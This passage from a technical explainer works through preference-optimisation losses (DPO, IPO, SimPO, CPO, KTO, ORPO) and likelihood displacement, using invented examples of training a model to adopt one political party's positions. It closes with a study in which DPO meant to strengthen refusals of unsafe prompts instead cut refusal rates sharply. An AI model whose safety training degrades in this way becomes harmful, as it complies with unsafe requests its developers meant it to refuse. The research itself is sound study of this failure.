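Rafailov and colleagues started with SFT for a different reason, which was to make the reference model resemble the source of the responses in the pairs. When no suitable SFT model existed, they therefore first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses. Both reasons may apply. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) found that all eight preference losses they compared benefited from an SFT stage.

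Another option is to add pairs in which the non-answer, C, is the rejected response. A unit step on A over C raises *s* and *a* by one and lowers *c* by one, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.57, 0.21 and 0.23. C is no longer the most likely response, but B's probability has doubled because B shares a feature with A that C lacks. A step on both kinds of pair gives 0.84, 0.04 and 0.12. Pairs against non-answers can therefore partly replace SFT, but they can't replace pairs against the close alternative.

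### IPO: a fixed target for the margin

In DPO, the push on a pair shrinks but never reaches zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, questioned the assumption that rewards for single responses can stand in for preferences between pairs. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the log-ratio difference a target value:

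L = (d - 1/(2τ))²

The number τ sets the target for *d*. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 148. If *d* exceeds 5, the loss rises again, and training brings *d* back down.

The underlying objective keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its other term uses the probabilities of winning comparisons directly, without converting them to rewards through the Bradley-Terry model, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the practical motive is that a model trained with DPO may end up always giving the same response, because DPO has no separately trained reward model to limit how far the language model moves.

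That risk is especially relevant when teaching a model to prefer one position. Raters often disagree about which of two helpful answers is better, but here the target party's comment is always chosen. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward, so training can keep lowering the DPO loss no matter how far the model has moved from the reference.

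A fixed target can also stop training too early. Chen and colleagues show that IPO moves every pair's margin by the same amount from its value under the reference model. If the reference model starts with a margin of -8 and the target is 5, the loss reaches zero at a margin of -3, where the rejected response is still 20 times as probable as the chosen one. So IPO with a low target may fail on the pairs where the model's default is furthest from the party's view. Like DPO's loss, IPO's loss depends only on *d*, so C doesn't affect it.

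### SimPO: average log-probability as the score

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to DPO's score, which measures change from the reference model even though that model plays no part when the trained model writes. In their DPO experiments, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) therefore scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model:

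L = -log σ(β × [average(chosen) - average(rejected)] - γ)

The constant γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 0.5 to 1.5 for γ and 2.0 to 2.5 for β. Their β is much larger than in DPO because averages are much smaller than sums. When they left out the division by length, the models wrote longer and worse responses.

They describe the average as roughly the quantity that guides generation. Some search methods do use it to rank complete candidates, but a program that samples one token at a time produces responses according to the sum.

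Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) offer another reading of γ in *RainbowPO*. They argue that it stands in for the reference model SimPO lacks, because adding a similar margin to ordinary DPO steadily reduced performance in their tests. The algebra supports this reading, since SimPO subtracts the constant γ where DPO subtracts the reference model's margin for each pair.

Averaging log-probability over tokens may work poorly for close alternatives. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens differ in only ten, and the model gives the other 90 the same probability in both. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the average gap in log-probability must reach 0.5 to meet the target margin, which is a total of 50, or 5 for each differing token. Until then the loss keeps pushing strongly, even when the chosen answer is already far more probable than the rejected one. This is only arithmetic, and Meng and colleagues didn't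 test such pairs.

SimPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't explicitly penalize drift from the starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured little drift, which they attribute to a small learning rate, training data from many domains, and the general robustness of language models. A dataset about one party's positions doesn't cover many domains, so a developer would need to check for drift.

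### CPO: an SFT term in place of the reference model

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) also drops the reference model, but it uses the summed log-probability and adds an SFT term to the loss:

L = -log σ(β × margin) - λ × log P(chosen)

λ sets the weight of the SFT term. With the strengths used in the example for both terms, a single combined step produces the last row of the table, where A has probability 0.77. The preference term separates A from B, and the SFT term takes probability away from C. ORPO also combines an SFT term with a preference term, but its preference term compares the odds of the two responses.

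DPO's reference model requires memory and an extra computation for each response, and CPO avoids both. CPO's SFT term limits drift by penalising any fall in the chosen response's probability, but it doesn't preserve the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training data.

### KTO: labels on single responses

The losses so far need two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label saying whether a single response is good or bad. Its name refers to two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the loss as a weight multiplied by one minus the value of the response, which gives:

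good response: λ₁ × [1 - σ(r - z)]

bad response: λ₂ × [1 - σ(z - r)]

Here *r* is the implicit reward from DPO, and *z* is a baseline equal to β times the average KL divergence from the reference model. A good response has a low loss when its implicit reward is well above the baseline, and a bad response has a low loss when its reward is well below it. (The comparison table in Meng and colleagues' paper prints the bad-response term with the opposite sign, which would reward bad responses.)

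A developer could use KTO to train on comments by candidates of different parties without finding two that answer the same question. The good and bad responses might then have no opening in common, so their openings would not cancel exactly in the loss.

KTO also weights mistakes differently from DPO, which gives the most weight to the pairs that the model has most wrong. In KTO, the weight is proportional to σ(r - z) × [1 - σ(r - z)], which is largest near the baseline and small at both extremes. If a good response has fallen far below the baseline, KTO does little to raise it. That may be useful when some labels are wrong, but less so when the model's default is far from the party's view.

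### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues sort preference losses by how they combine the two responses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change the loss. DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise, as are the preference terms of ORPO and CPO. A pointwise loss treats each response separately, raising the chosen response's score and lowering the rejected one's regardless of the gap between them. Unlikelihood training is pointwise, and so is KTO by this definition, although Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't compare it.

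Unlikelihood training has in fact returned in a newer form. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), a loss from 2024, adds an odds-based penalty to the SFT loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that its preference term simplifies to:

-log P(chosen) - log(1 - P(rejected))

This is the loss of Welleck and colleagues with α = 1, except that it applies to whole responses and uses probabilities adjusted for length. The adjustment keeps the penalty from vanishing on long responses.

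The distinction determines what happens to shared features. Let *u* be how strongly the loss pushes log P(A) up, and *v* how strongly it pushes log P(B) down. In the Swiss example, the shared feature *s* moves by 0.8 × (u - v). A pairwise loss always has *u* equal to *v*, so *s* doesn't change. In the unlikelihood step, *u* was 1 and *v* only 0.11, so *s* rose by 0.71, which took probability from C and gave some of it to B. KTO with equal weights starts with *u* equal to *v* if both answers are in the same batch, but a developer can make *s* rise by increasing λ₁.

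Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste capacity the model could use on harder pairs, because they keep shifting all the scores for a prompt even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. That would explain why pairwise losses did better in their tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. But they leave open whether removing the shared shift always helps, and their main comparisons of the two types of loss started from a model that had been through SFT. A model that still answers neutrally starts to take a side only when training moves the shared feature.

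## Odds-ratio preference optimisation step by step

ORPO combines imitation and contrast in a single training run by adding a preference term to the SFT loss. Hong and colleagues designed it for models that haven't been through SFT. They argue that a small penalty on the rejected response is enough, and they repeated this claim in the version they published at a conference in November 2024.

### From token probabilities to the loss

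ORPO starts from the average log-probability of each response. For a response of *n* tokens, raising *e* to this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

p(y) = P(y)^(1/n)

From here on, capital P is the probability of the whole response and lower-case p is its length-normalised value. For example, a response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has P = 0.10 and p = 0.46.

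Take an invented pair in which the chosen response has p = 0.5 and the rejected response has p = 0.4. ORPO turns each value into odds by dividing it by one minus itself, then divides one result by the other:

odds(chosen) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.00

odds(rejected) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

odds ratio = 1.00 / 0.67 = 1.5

The preference term passes the logarithm of this ratio through the logistic function σ and takes the negative logarithm, just as DPO does with its log-ratio difference:

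preference term = -log σ(log 1.5) = -log 0.6 = 0.511

This term is 0.693 when the two responses have equal odds, and it approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. The full loss adds it to the SFT loss with a weight of λ (lambda), here 0.1:

L = -log p(chosen) + λ × preference term = 0.693 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.744

The SFT term is also an average over tokens. If a developer summed the SFT loss instead and kept the same λ, the preference term would have 100 times less weight relative to the SFT term on a 100-token response.

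The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that, unlike CPO, ORPO compares odds and normalises for length.

### One small training step

Let g be the gradient of a response's average log-probability. The gradient of the preference term is:

-δ × [g(chosen) / (1 - p(chosen)) - g(rejected) / (1 - p(rejected))]

δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio)

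Hong and colleagues print this formula without the leading minus sign, because their derivation starts from log σ instead of -log σ. A descent step using their version would favour the rejected response. Training programs compute the gradient from the loss itself, so the missing sign doesn't affect the models.

In the worked pair, δ is 1 / 2.5, or 0.4. The preference term pulls the chosen response up with a strength of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and pushes the rejected one down with a strength of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667. At λ = 0.1 these strengths become 0.08 and 0.067, while the SFT term pulls the chosen response up with a strength of 1, so training is mostly imitation and the preference term makes only a small correction.

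How far the two responses' log-probabilities move also depends on how similar the responses are. The table assumes gradients of equal length and a gradient cosine ρ of 0.9, the figure used earlier for two answers that share most of their sentences. The numbers are first-order rates for a very small step, scaled so that SFT alone raises the chosen response's average log-probability by 1.

| Loss | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the averaged margin |
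|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.115 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.247 |

ORPO separates the pair faster than SFT, slightly faster at λ = 0.1 and about two and a half times as fast at λ = 1. But the rejected response still becomes more likely, and slightly faster than under SFT. The preference term pushes the chosen response up by 0.8, and 0.72 of that carries over to the rejected response, more than the 0.667 by which the term pushes it down directly. Increasing λ can't reverse this, because it multiplies both effects. The rejected response in this pair would become less likely only if ρ were below 0.06 at λ = 0.1, or below 0.37 at λ = 1.

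This makes ORPO a partial exception to the rule that a pairwise loss doesn't affect shared features. Its preference term depends only on the difference between two log odds, so it pushes equally hard on each response's log odds, but it pushes equally hard on their log-probabilities only when the two responses have the same p. When the chosen response has the higher p, the term also raises the probability of the features the two share. If the model starts out preferring the close alternative, the term instead lowers the probability of those shared features, including any shared reasoning, and the SFT term has to make up for that.

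### ORPO on the three Swiss answers

The invented Swiss example shows what happens over larger steps. As before, A, B and C start at 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the step size is one. Each answer counts as a single token, so p and P are the same.

| Loss | A, B, C after one step | A, B, C after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | 0.49, 0.18, 0.32 | 0.81, 0.10, 0.09 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.51, 0.17, 0.32 | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 |
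| ORPO, λ = 1 | 0.67, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.87, 0.05, 0.08 |

At λ = 0.1, ORPO is almost indistinguishable from SFT. At λ = 1, it halves the final probability of the close alternative, B, and unlike a purely contrastive step, it does not leave the model stuck on the neutral answer. Even at λ = 1, the probability of B still rises at first, since a step half as long in the same direction would leave it at 0.11.

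Most of the contrast happens in the first step. By the start of the second, A is well ahead of B, and at λ = 1 the direct push against B has dropped from 0.56 to 0.05.

### What happened in real models at different values of lambda

Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M with ORPO at λ = 1.0 on the same dialogue data as in their SFT pilot. This time, the log-probability of the rejected replies fell during training, while that of the chosen replies was about as high as under SFT alone.

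That is a better result than the first-order table gives for λ = 1, but the two are compatible. Two replies in a dialogue dataset can differ in most of their sentences, so their gradients may well have a cosine below the 0.37 that the worked pair would need. The measured curves also cover a whole training run, during which ρ and the probabilities change. The curves show that ORPO can lower the probability of rejected responses in general, but they are weak evidence that it does so for close alternatives.

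The results were less clear for a larger model, Mistral 7B. The researchers trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with ranked responses, using three values of λ.

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Didn't fall, and stayed close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further, so the margin widened |

The fall in the likelihood of chosen responses at λ = 1.0 is likelihood displacement. It occurred even though the SFT term directly rewards the chosen response, so that term reduces the risk of displacement but does not eliminate it.

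The paper's headline benchmark scores come from models trained with λ = 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. At Mistral's setting, the probability of the rejected responses didn't fall, so its good scores can't be evidence that ORPO suppressed those responses in the sense of making them less likely than before. The scores are consistent with the claim that a small penalty is enough to produce generally helpful answers, but a developer who needs the model to stop giving one particular wrong answer needs more than that.

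On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in multi-turn conversations, Mistral did worse at λ = 1.0 than at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on science, humanities and role play. Hong and colleagues infer that a high λ adapts the model too closely to the chosen responses in the training data, which hurts performance on questions with one right answer. Political answers resemble the open-ended categories in form, but a party's position on a policy is a matter of fact, so it's hard to say whether a higher λ would help or hurt on political questions.

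Gorbatovski and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 when training Llama 3.1 8B with the original form of ORPO, and 1.0 worked best. That is ten times the value used for the main Mistral model, so copying λ from a paper is risky. For teaching a position, training at a few values and counting how often the model writes the close alternative would be more informative.

ORPO also seems to make a model's answers to the same prompt more uniform, which is useful if the aim is a single position. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured their similarity using another model's numerical representations of the text. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT and DPO. Answers to different prompts were less alike after ORPO (0.52 against 0.60), so the model wasn't just giving the same answer to every prompt. They report the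 same pattern for Llama-2, but say that their DPO version wrote outputs they couldn't evaluate, so that comparison is weak evidence. For both models, two answers that use the same arguments to reach different conclusions could score as similar.

### When the penalty is strong

The factor 1 / (1 - p) in the gradient, where p is a response's probability, distinguishes ORPO from losses based on probability ratios. It grows with p, from 1.1 at p = 0.1 to 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient most when the probability is high. In their March 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues mistakenly write that it amplifies the gradient when the probability is low. They give the correct direction in the next sentence, where they write that the model adapts faster to the chosen responses as their likelihood increases.

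For the chosen response, though, the factor doesn't act alone. δ also contains 1 - p(chosen), and the two cancel. The preference term's whole pull on the chosen response comes to:

p(rejected) / D

D = p(chosen) × [1 - p(rejected)] + p(rejected) × [1 - p(chosen)]

When the rejected response has a likelihood of 0.4, this pull is 0.95 if the chosen response has a likelihood of 0.1, 0.80 if it is 0.5 and 0.69 if it is 0.9. As the preprint claims, the preference term pulls somewhat harder on an unlikely chosen response, but this is due to δ.

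Hong and colleagues also point out that δ approaches zero once the chosen response is far ahead. As it does, the preference term's push against the rejected response fades, but its pull on the chosen response does not. With the chosen response at 0.9 and the rejected one at 0.4, δ is 0.07 and the push is 0.11, but the pull is still 0.69.

For close alternatives, the most relevant case is when both responses have the same p. The upward pull and the downward push are then both 0.5 / (1 - p), which is 0.56 at p = 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.9. ORPO's penalty therefore gets stronger as SFT makes two similar answers more likely together. This is useful, but the penalty may be too weak to lower the rejected response until late in training. With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the rejected response starts to fall only once both responses have reached about 0.94 per token, and at λ = 0.1 they would have to reach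 0.994. A model that gives its training examples such high probabilities has nearly memorised them.

### Odds in name only

ORPO computes the odds from the length-normalised p, which Gorbatovski and colleagues note is no longer strictly a probability. The p values of different responses to one prompt can add up to far more than one. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of *k* mean the model is *k* times more likely to write the response than not to write it, but that would be true only if the odds came from the real probability P.

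A 100-token response with p = 0.5 has a real probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, even though ORPO's formula gives it odds of 1, which would normally mean that the model writes it half the time. If both responses in the worked pair are 100 tokens long, their odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a real probability ratio of 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion. The odds ratio in a training log is therefore a very poor guide to how often users will see one answer rather than the other.

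The odds ratio is best understood as a formula that happens to have useful gradients, and length normalisation is also the only reason it differs from a ratio of probabilities. Without normalisation, P would be so small for any response longer than a few words that 1 - P would be practically one. The odds would then equal the probability, the factor 1 / (1 - P) would disappear, and ORPO's preference term would be the same as CPO's with β = 1.

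### Odds ratios or probability ratios

Hong and colleagues give a statistical argument for using odds. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers at random between zero and one and treated each pair as the probabilities of two responses. The log odds ratio varied much more widely than the log probability ratio, especially when they multiplied the latter by a β of 0.2. The log-sigmoid loss is small only when its input is large, so with a probability ratio the two probabilities would have to be further apart to reach the same loss, and training would suppress the rejected response too much. They consider this especially harmful in a model that hasn't yet learned how to respond in the new domain.

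Suppose training continues until the preference term falls to 0.105, with the probability of the chosen response fixed at 0.5. With the odds ratio, the probability of the rejected response has to fall to 0.10. With the probability ratio, it has to fall to 0.056 when β = 1 and to less than 0.00001 when β = 0.2.

But much of this is a matter of scale. For such random numbers, the log odds ratio has about 1.8 times the spread of the log probability ratio, so setting β to 1.8 would give the two the same spread. The recommended β for SimPO is higher still, and values below one are usually used with losses such as DPO that sum log-probabilities. With 100-token responses, the worked pair has a summed margin of 22.3, which a β of 0.1 scales to 2.23, much larger than the log odds ratio of 0.405. The comparison with β = 0.2 is therefore unfair to those methods.

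The shape of the penalty also differs. The next table shows how strongly the penalty pushes against the rejected response when the chosen response has p = 0.5 and β = 1.

| p(rejected) | Push with odds ratio | Push with probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The odds-ratio loss pushes harder against the rejected response while it is still a likely alternative, and more weakly once it has become unlikely. This suits a loss that runs alongside SFT, and it is probably a better argument for ORPO than the one about spread.

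Hong and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they trained on UltraFeedback with each ratio, keeping the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) the same. With the probability ratio, the log-probabilities of rejected responses quickly fell below -4, which on the averaged scale means a probability of under 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

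The result agrees with their argument and with the table, but it doesn't show that odds are the better choice. The ablation used the same hyperparameters for both losses, without adjusting the learning rate or β to the probability ratio, so it doesn't separate the effect of the loss's scale from that of its shape. It also measured only log-probabilities, not the quality of what the two models wrote. And a lower probability for the rejected responses is partly what a developer teaching a position wants, provided that the target's probability doesn't fall too.

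Zhao and colleagues show how close the two losses are. They prove that ORPO's preference term is never larger than:

-log σ([average(chosen) - average(rejected)] / (1 - p(rejected)))

Here average(y) is the average log-probability. In the worked pair, this bound is 0.524 and the true value is 0.511, and the gap shrinks as the two responses get closer in p. They state the result for pairs in which the chosen response is already ahead, but it also holds when the rejected response is ahead, because a response's log odds rise more and more steeply with its log-probability. For pairs with similar p, ORPO's preference term is therefore nearly SimPO's without the target margin, with β set automatically to 1 / (1 - p(rejected)). When p(rejected) is 0.5 to 0.6, β is 2 to 2.5, the range that SimPO's designers recommend.

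The case for odds over probabilities is modest. Odds provide a reasonable scale that adapts to each pair and needs no tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues later added a tunable β to ORPO and tuned every loss separately, using odds instead of a ratio to the reference model made no consistent difference.

### The SFT component inside the preference term

ORPO's preference term already contains an SFT loss. σ of a log odds ratio equals the chosen response's odds divided by the sum of both odds, which simplifies to p(chosen) × [1 - p(rejected)] / D. Taking the negative logarithm gives the identity that Gorbatovski and colleagues derive:

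preference term = -log p(chosen) - log(1 - p(rejected)) + log D

The first two parts, the SFT loss and the unlikelihood penalty, are ASFT's preference term. With the same λ, the full losses are related by:

L(ORPO) = L(ASFT) + λ × log D

D is never more than one, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's loss is never higher than ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues also require the two probabilities to add up to at most one, but the result holds without that condition, which length-normalised values may not meet. In the worked pair at λ = 0.1, D is 0.5, and the losses are 0.744 for ORPO and 0.813 for ASFT.

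The log D part links the two responses. Without it, the loss would pull the chosen response up with a strength of 1 regardless of the rejected one. In the worked pair, log D reduces that pull to 0.8.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the explicit SFT term may be redundant, and that it would be better to run SFT first and then train with the preference term alone. The algebra by itself is weak support for this, because a plain probability ratio can be rewritten in the same way, as -log p(chosen) + log(p(chosen) + p(rejected)). That ratio still pushes the chosen response up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Unlike SFT, the preference term does little to raise features that both responses share. In the worked pair, its upward push exceeds its downward push by only 0.13, compared with 1 for SFT.

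Their experiment is more convincing. With Llama 3.1 8B and one dataset, running SFT as a separate first stage and dropping it from the loss raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%. Keeping the SFT term in the loss after that first stage gave only 13.4%, so the term lowered the win rate once the model had already been fine-tuned.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar with a length-normalised version of DPO. They started from a Llama-3 8B model that already followed instructions. Adding an SFT term lowered its win rate by 4.4 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by only about one point with Llama-3 70B as the judge. Neither study trained a position, but both suggest dropping the SFT term when the model already takes the right side in the right style. This doesn't apply to a model that still gives neutral answers, because in ORPO's original form only the SFT term reliably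 makes the shared features more likely.

### What ORPO saves

DPO needs four forward passes per pair to compute its four log-probabilities, where a forward pass is one run of a text through a model. ORPO has no reference model, so it needs only two, as Hong and colleagues point out. It also saves the memory the reference model would take up, about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

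ORPO runs half as many forward passes as DPO but takes only about a quarter less time per pair, because both methods also compute gradients for the model in training, which takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. Counting a forward pass as one unit, DPO takes about eight units per pair (four forward, four for the gradients) and ORPO about six (two forward, four for the gradients). SFT on the chosen response alone takes about three.

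Developers can also avoid much of DPO's extra memory use and computation. The reference model never changes, so they can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory before training starts. With low-rank adapters, switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so they don't need a second copy.

The number of passes through the data can matter more than any of this. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO for 10 epochs, keeping the version with the lowest evaluation loss for most of their models, while their DPO models had one epoch of SFT and up to three of DPO. By the same rough count, 10 epochs of ORPO take 60 units of compute per pair, and the DPO pipeline takes up to 27. But their headline Mistral model needed only one epoch, and at that length ORPO clearly uses less compute.

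## What goes wrong when chosen and rejected responses are very similar

As earlier examples showed, a preference loss can improve while both responses become less likely, which means some other response must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They define it as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses over the dataset. They call it catastrophic if the responses that become more likely are much worse than the chosen one, such as responses that mean the opposite.

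Even fully minimising the DPO loss doesn't rule this out. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the loss stays at its minimum if one multiplies the probabilities of all of a prompt's responses in the data by the same factor and assigns the remaining probability to any other responses.

### When the chosen response loses probability

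Let g(A) and g(B) again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Their inner product, g(A)·g(B), multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, so it is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. With A chosen and B rejected, a small step on a pairwise loss moves the parameters along g(A) - g(B). The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to:

log P(A): |g(A)|² - g(A)·g(B)

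log P(B): g(A)·g(B) - |g(B)|²

So A loses probability when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of A's gradient. The margin changes by the first line minus the second, which equals |g(A) - g(B)|². This is never negative, so the loss improves whether A's probability rises or falls.

The condition for A's probability to fall can also be written with the cosine ρ, as |g(B)| × ρ > |g(A)|. Similarity alone therefore can't lower A's probability, because the condition fails when the gradients have equal lengths. If the two responses are identical, the model doesn't change. But the more similar the responses are, the smaller the difference in length needed to lower A's probability. At ρ = 0.5, B's gradient has to be more than twice as long as A's, and at ρ = 0.9, more than 1.11 times as long.

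Suppose ρ is 0.9 and B's gradient is 1.3 times as long as A's. Each step then lowers A's log-probability by 0.17 for every 0.52 it lowers B's. If A and B started equally probable and these rates held, A would have lost two thirds of its probability by the time it was ten times as probable as B.

Training can move probability from both responses in a pair to a response outside it. Suppose the chosen answer is "No", the rejected answer is "Never", and the model can also answer "Yes". Their probabilities start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An update that raises their scores (logits) by 1, 0 and 3 changes the probabilities to 0.24, 0.05 and 0.71. "No" was 1.7 times as probable as "Never" and is now 4.5 times as probable, so the preference loss has fallen, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

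### Why a third answer can gain the most

This kind of counterintuitive update can be explained by how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. It also has a list of the same length for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists.

Give the three answers invented unembeddings of two numbers each, where the first stands for disagreement and the second for how ordinary a reply the word is:

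"No": (3, 1)

"Never": (3, 0)

"Yes": (-3, 3)

Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, which is (0, 1). The two words share the disagreement feature, so it cancels, as the shared feature did in the Swiss example. The difference contains only ordinariness, and "Yes" has more of that than "No" does. A step of size one raises the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Yes" by 3, and leaves the score of "Never" unchanged.

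Razin and colleagues prove the general version for one-token responses. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, the change in log-probability of a token outside the pair is proportional to the inner product of its unembedding with the difference vector (the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's). In the pairs they examined, most of that difference was perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding, so it pointed largely at something other than the chosen token's meaning.

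This can happen only because the hidden embedding changes during training. If it stays fixed and only the unembeddings train, a single pair of one-token responses raises the chosen response's log-probability at a rate proportional to 1 - P(A) + P(B), which is never negative. The same formula applies to the three-answer Swiss model, which is why contrastive steps always made the voucher answer more likely there. This guarantee doesn't hold in a real model, because its hidden embeddings change too.

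This result also counts against an explanation that Ren and Sutherland suggested, in which displacement is caused by a "squeezing effect": pushing down a rejected response sends most of the freed probability to whatever is already most probable. In the simple linear setting they analysed, the upward push on the chosen response always outweighs this effect. Squeezing may still influence where the probability goes in a larger model, but it can't be the full reason that chosen responses become less probable.

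### Tests with one-word answers

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training on many examples, long responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues designed a test to remove most of these factors. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it would make a given statement, with a one-word answer. After one pass of SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten randomly selected prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two points in training, averaged over the runs.

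| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

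The probability of the chosen word fell in every row. When the two words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which a user would hardly notice. When the two words had similar meanings, some of it went to words that contradict the chosen one. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Gemma-2B's drop from 0.65 to 0.44 was harmful, although it was much smaller than Llama-3-8B's harmless drop from 0.99 to 0.03.

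The harm could also be temporary. In runs that trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. After 25 steps, lower-case "no" had the largest gain, 0.90. Stopping after five steps would have left a model that often gave the opposite answer, and a developer who trained for longer might never have noticed the problem.

Displacement also occurred in models that skipped the SFT stage. The chosen word's probability fell in these models too, although only Gemma-2B shifted towards words with a different meaning. Displacement also wasn't specific to the DPO loss. Training OLMo-1B with IPO lowered the probability of "No" from 0.88 to 0.01 and raised the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure". But these experiments used selected pairs and trained on one prompt at a time, so they provide little evidence of how often displacement happens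 in practice.

### Measuring the similarity that matters

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every token, and these embeddings affect displacement too. Razin and colleagues derive a score from them that a developer can compute before training. Let S be the sum of the hidden embeddings over a response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair is:

CHES = S(chosen)·S(rejected) - |S(chosen)|²

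This has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The exact formula multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between -2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested, so the score sets them all to one. This approximation is rough, but computing the score takes only one forward pass over the data.

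To test it, they scored pairs from UltraFeedback and picked subsets of 512 pairs around the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They then trained each model with DPO on each subset separately, three times. The higher a subset's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subset it rose. The pattern held on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

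The researchers also sorted pairs by two simpler measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement, and chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset. Close alternatives therefore aren't dangerous to train on merely because they share most of their words. Pal and colleagues had found in controlled settings in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, but edit distance isn't a good predictor of it in ordinary data.

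The CHES score partly measures length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with each other (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Length, as well as meaning, may therefore have contributed to the perfect ordering in the test. To remove this effect, the researchers filtered with a second version of the score that uses averages instead of sums.

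Length may still cause trouble. A response with more tokens usually has a gradient with a larger norm, and the first-order condition requires a large gradient norm for the rejected response. If a developer pairs short party statements with long rejected ones, trimming the rejected ones to a similar length would be a simple precaution, though none of these studies tested it.

### Training to refuse that produced compliance

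The most serious result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each of about 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the refusal became the chosen response. If both or neither were refusals, the chosen response was the one a reward model scored higher. They held back 15% of the prompts for testing.

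After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. No part of the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

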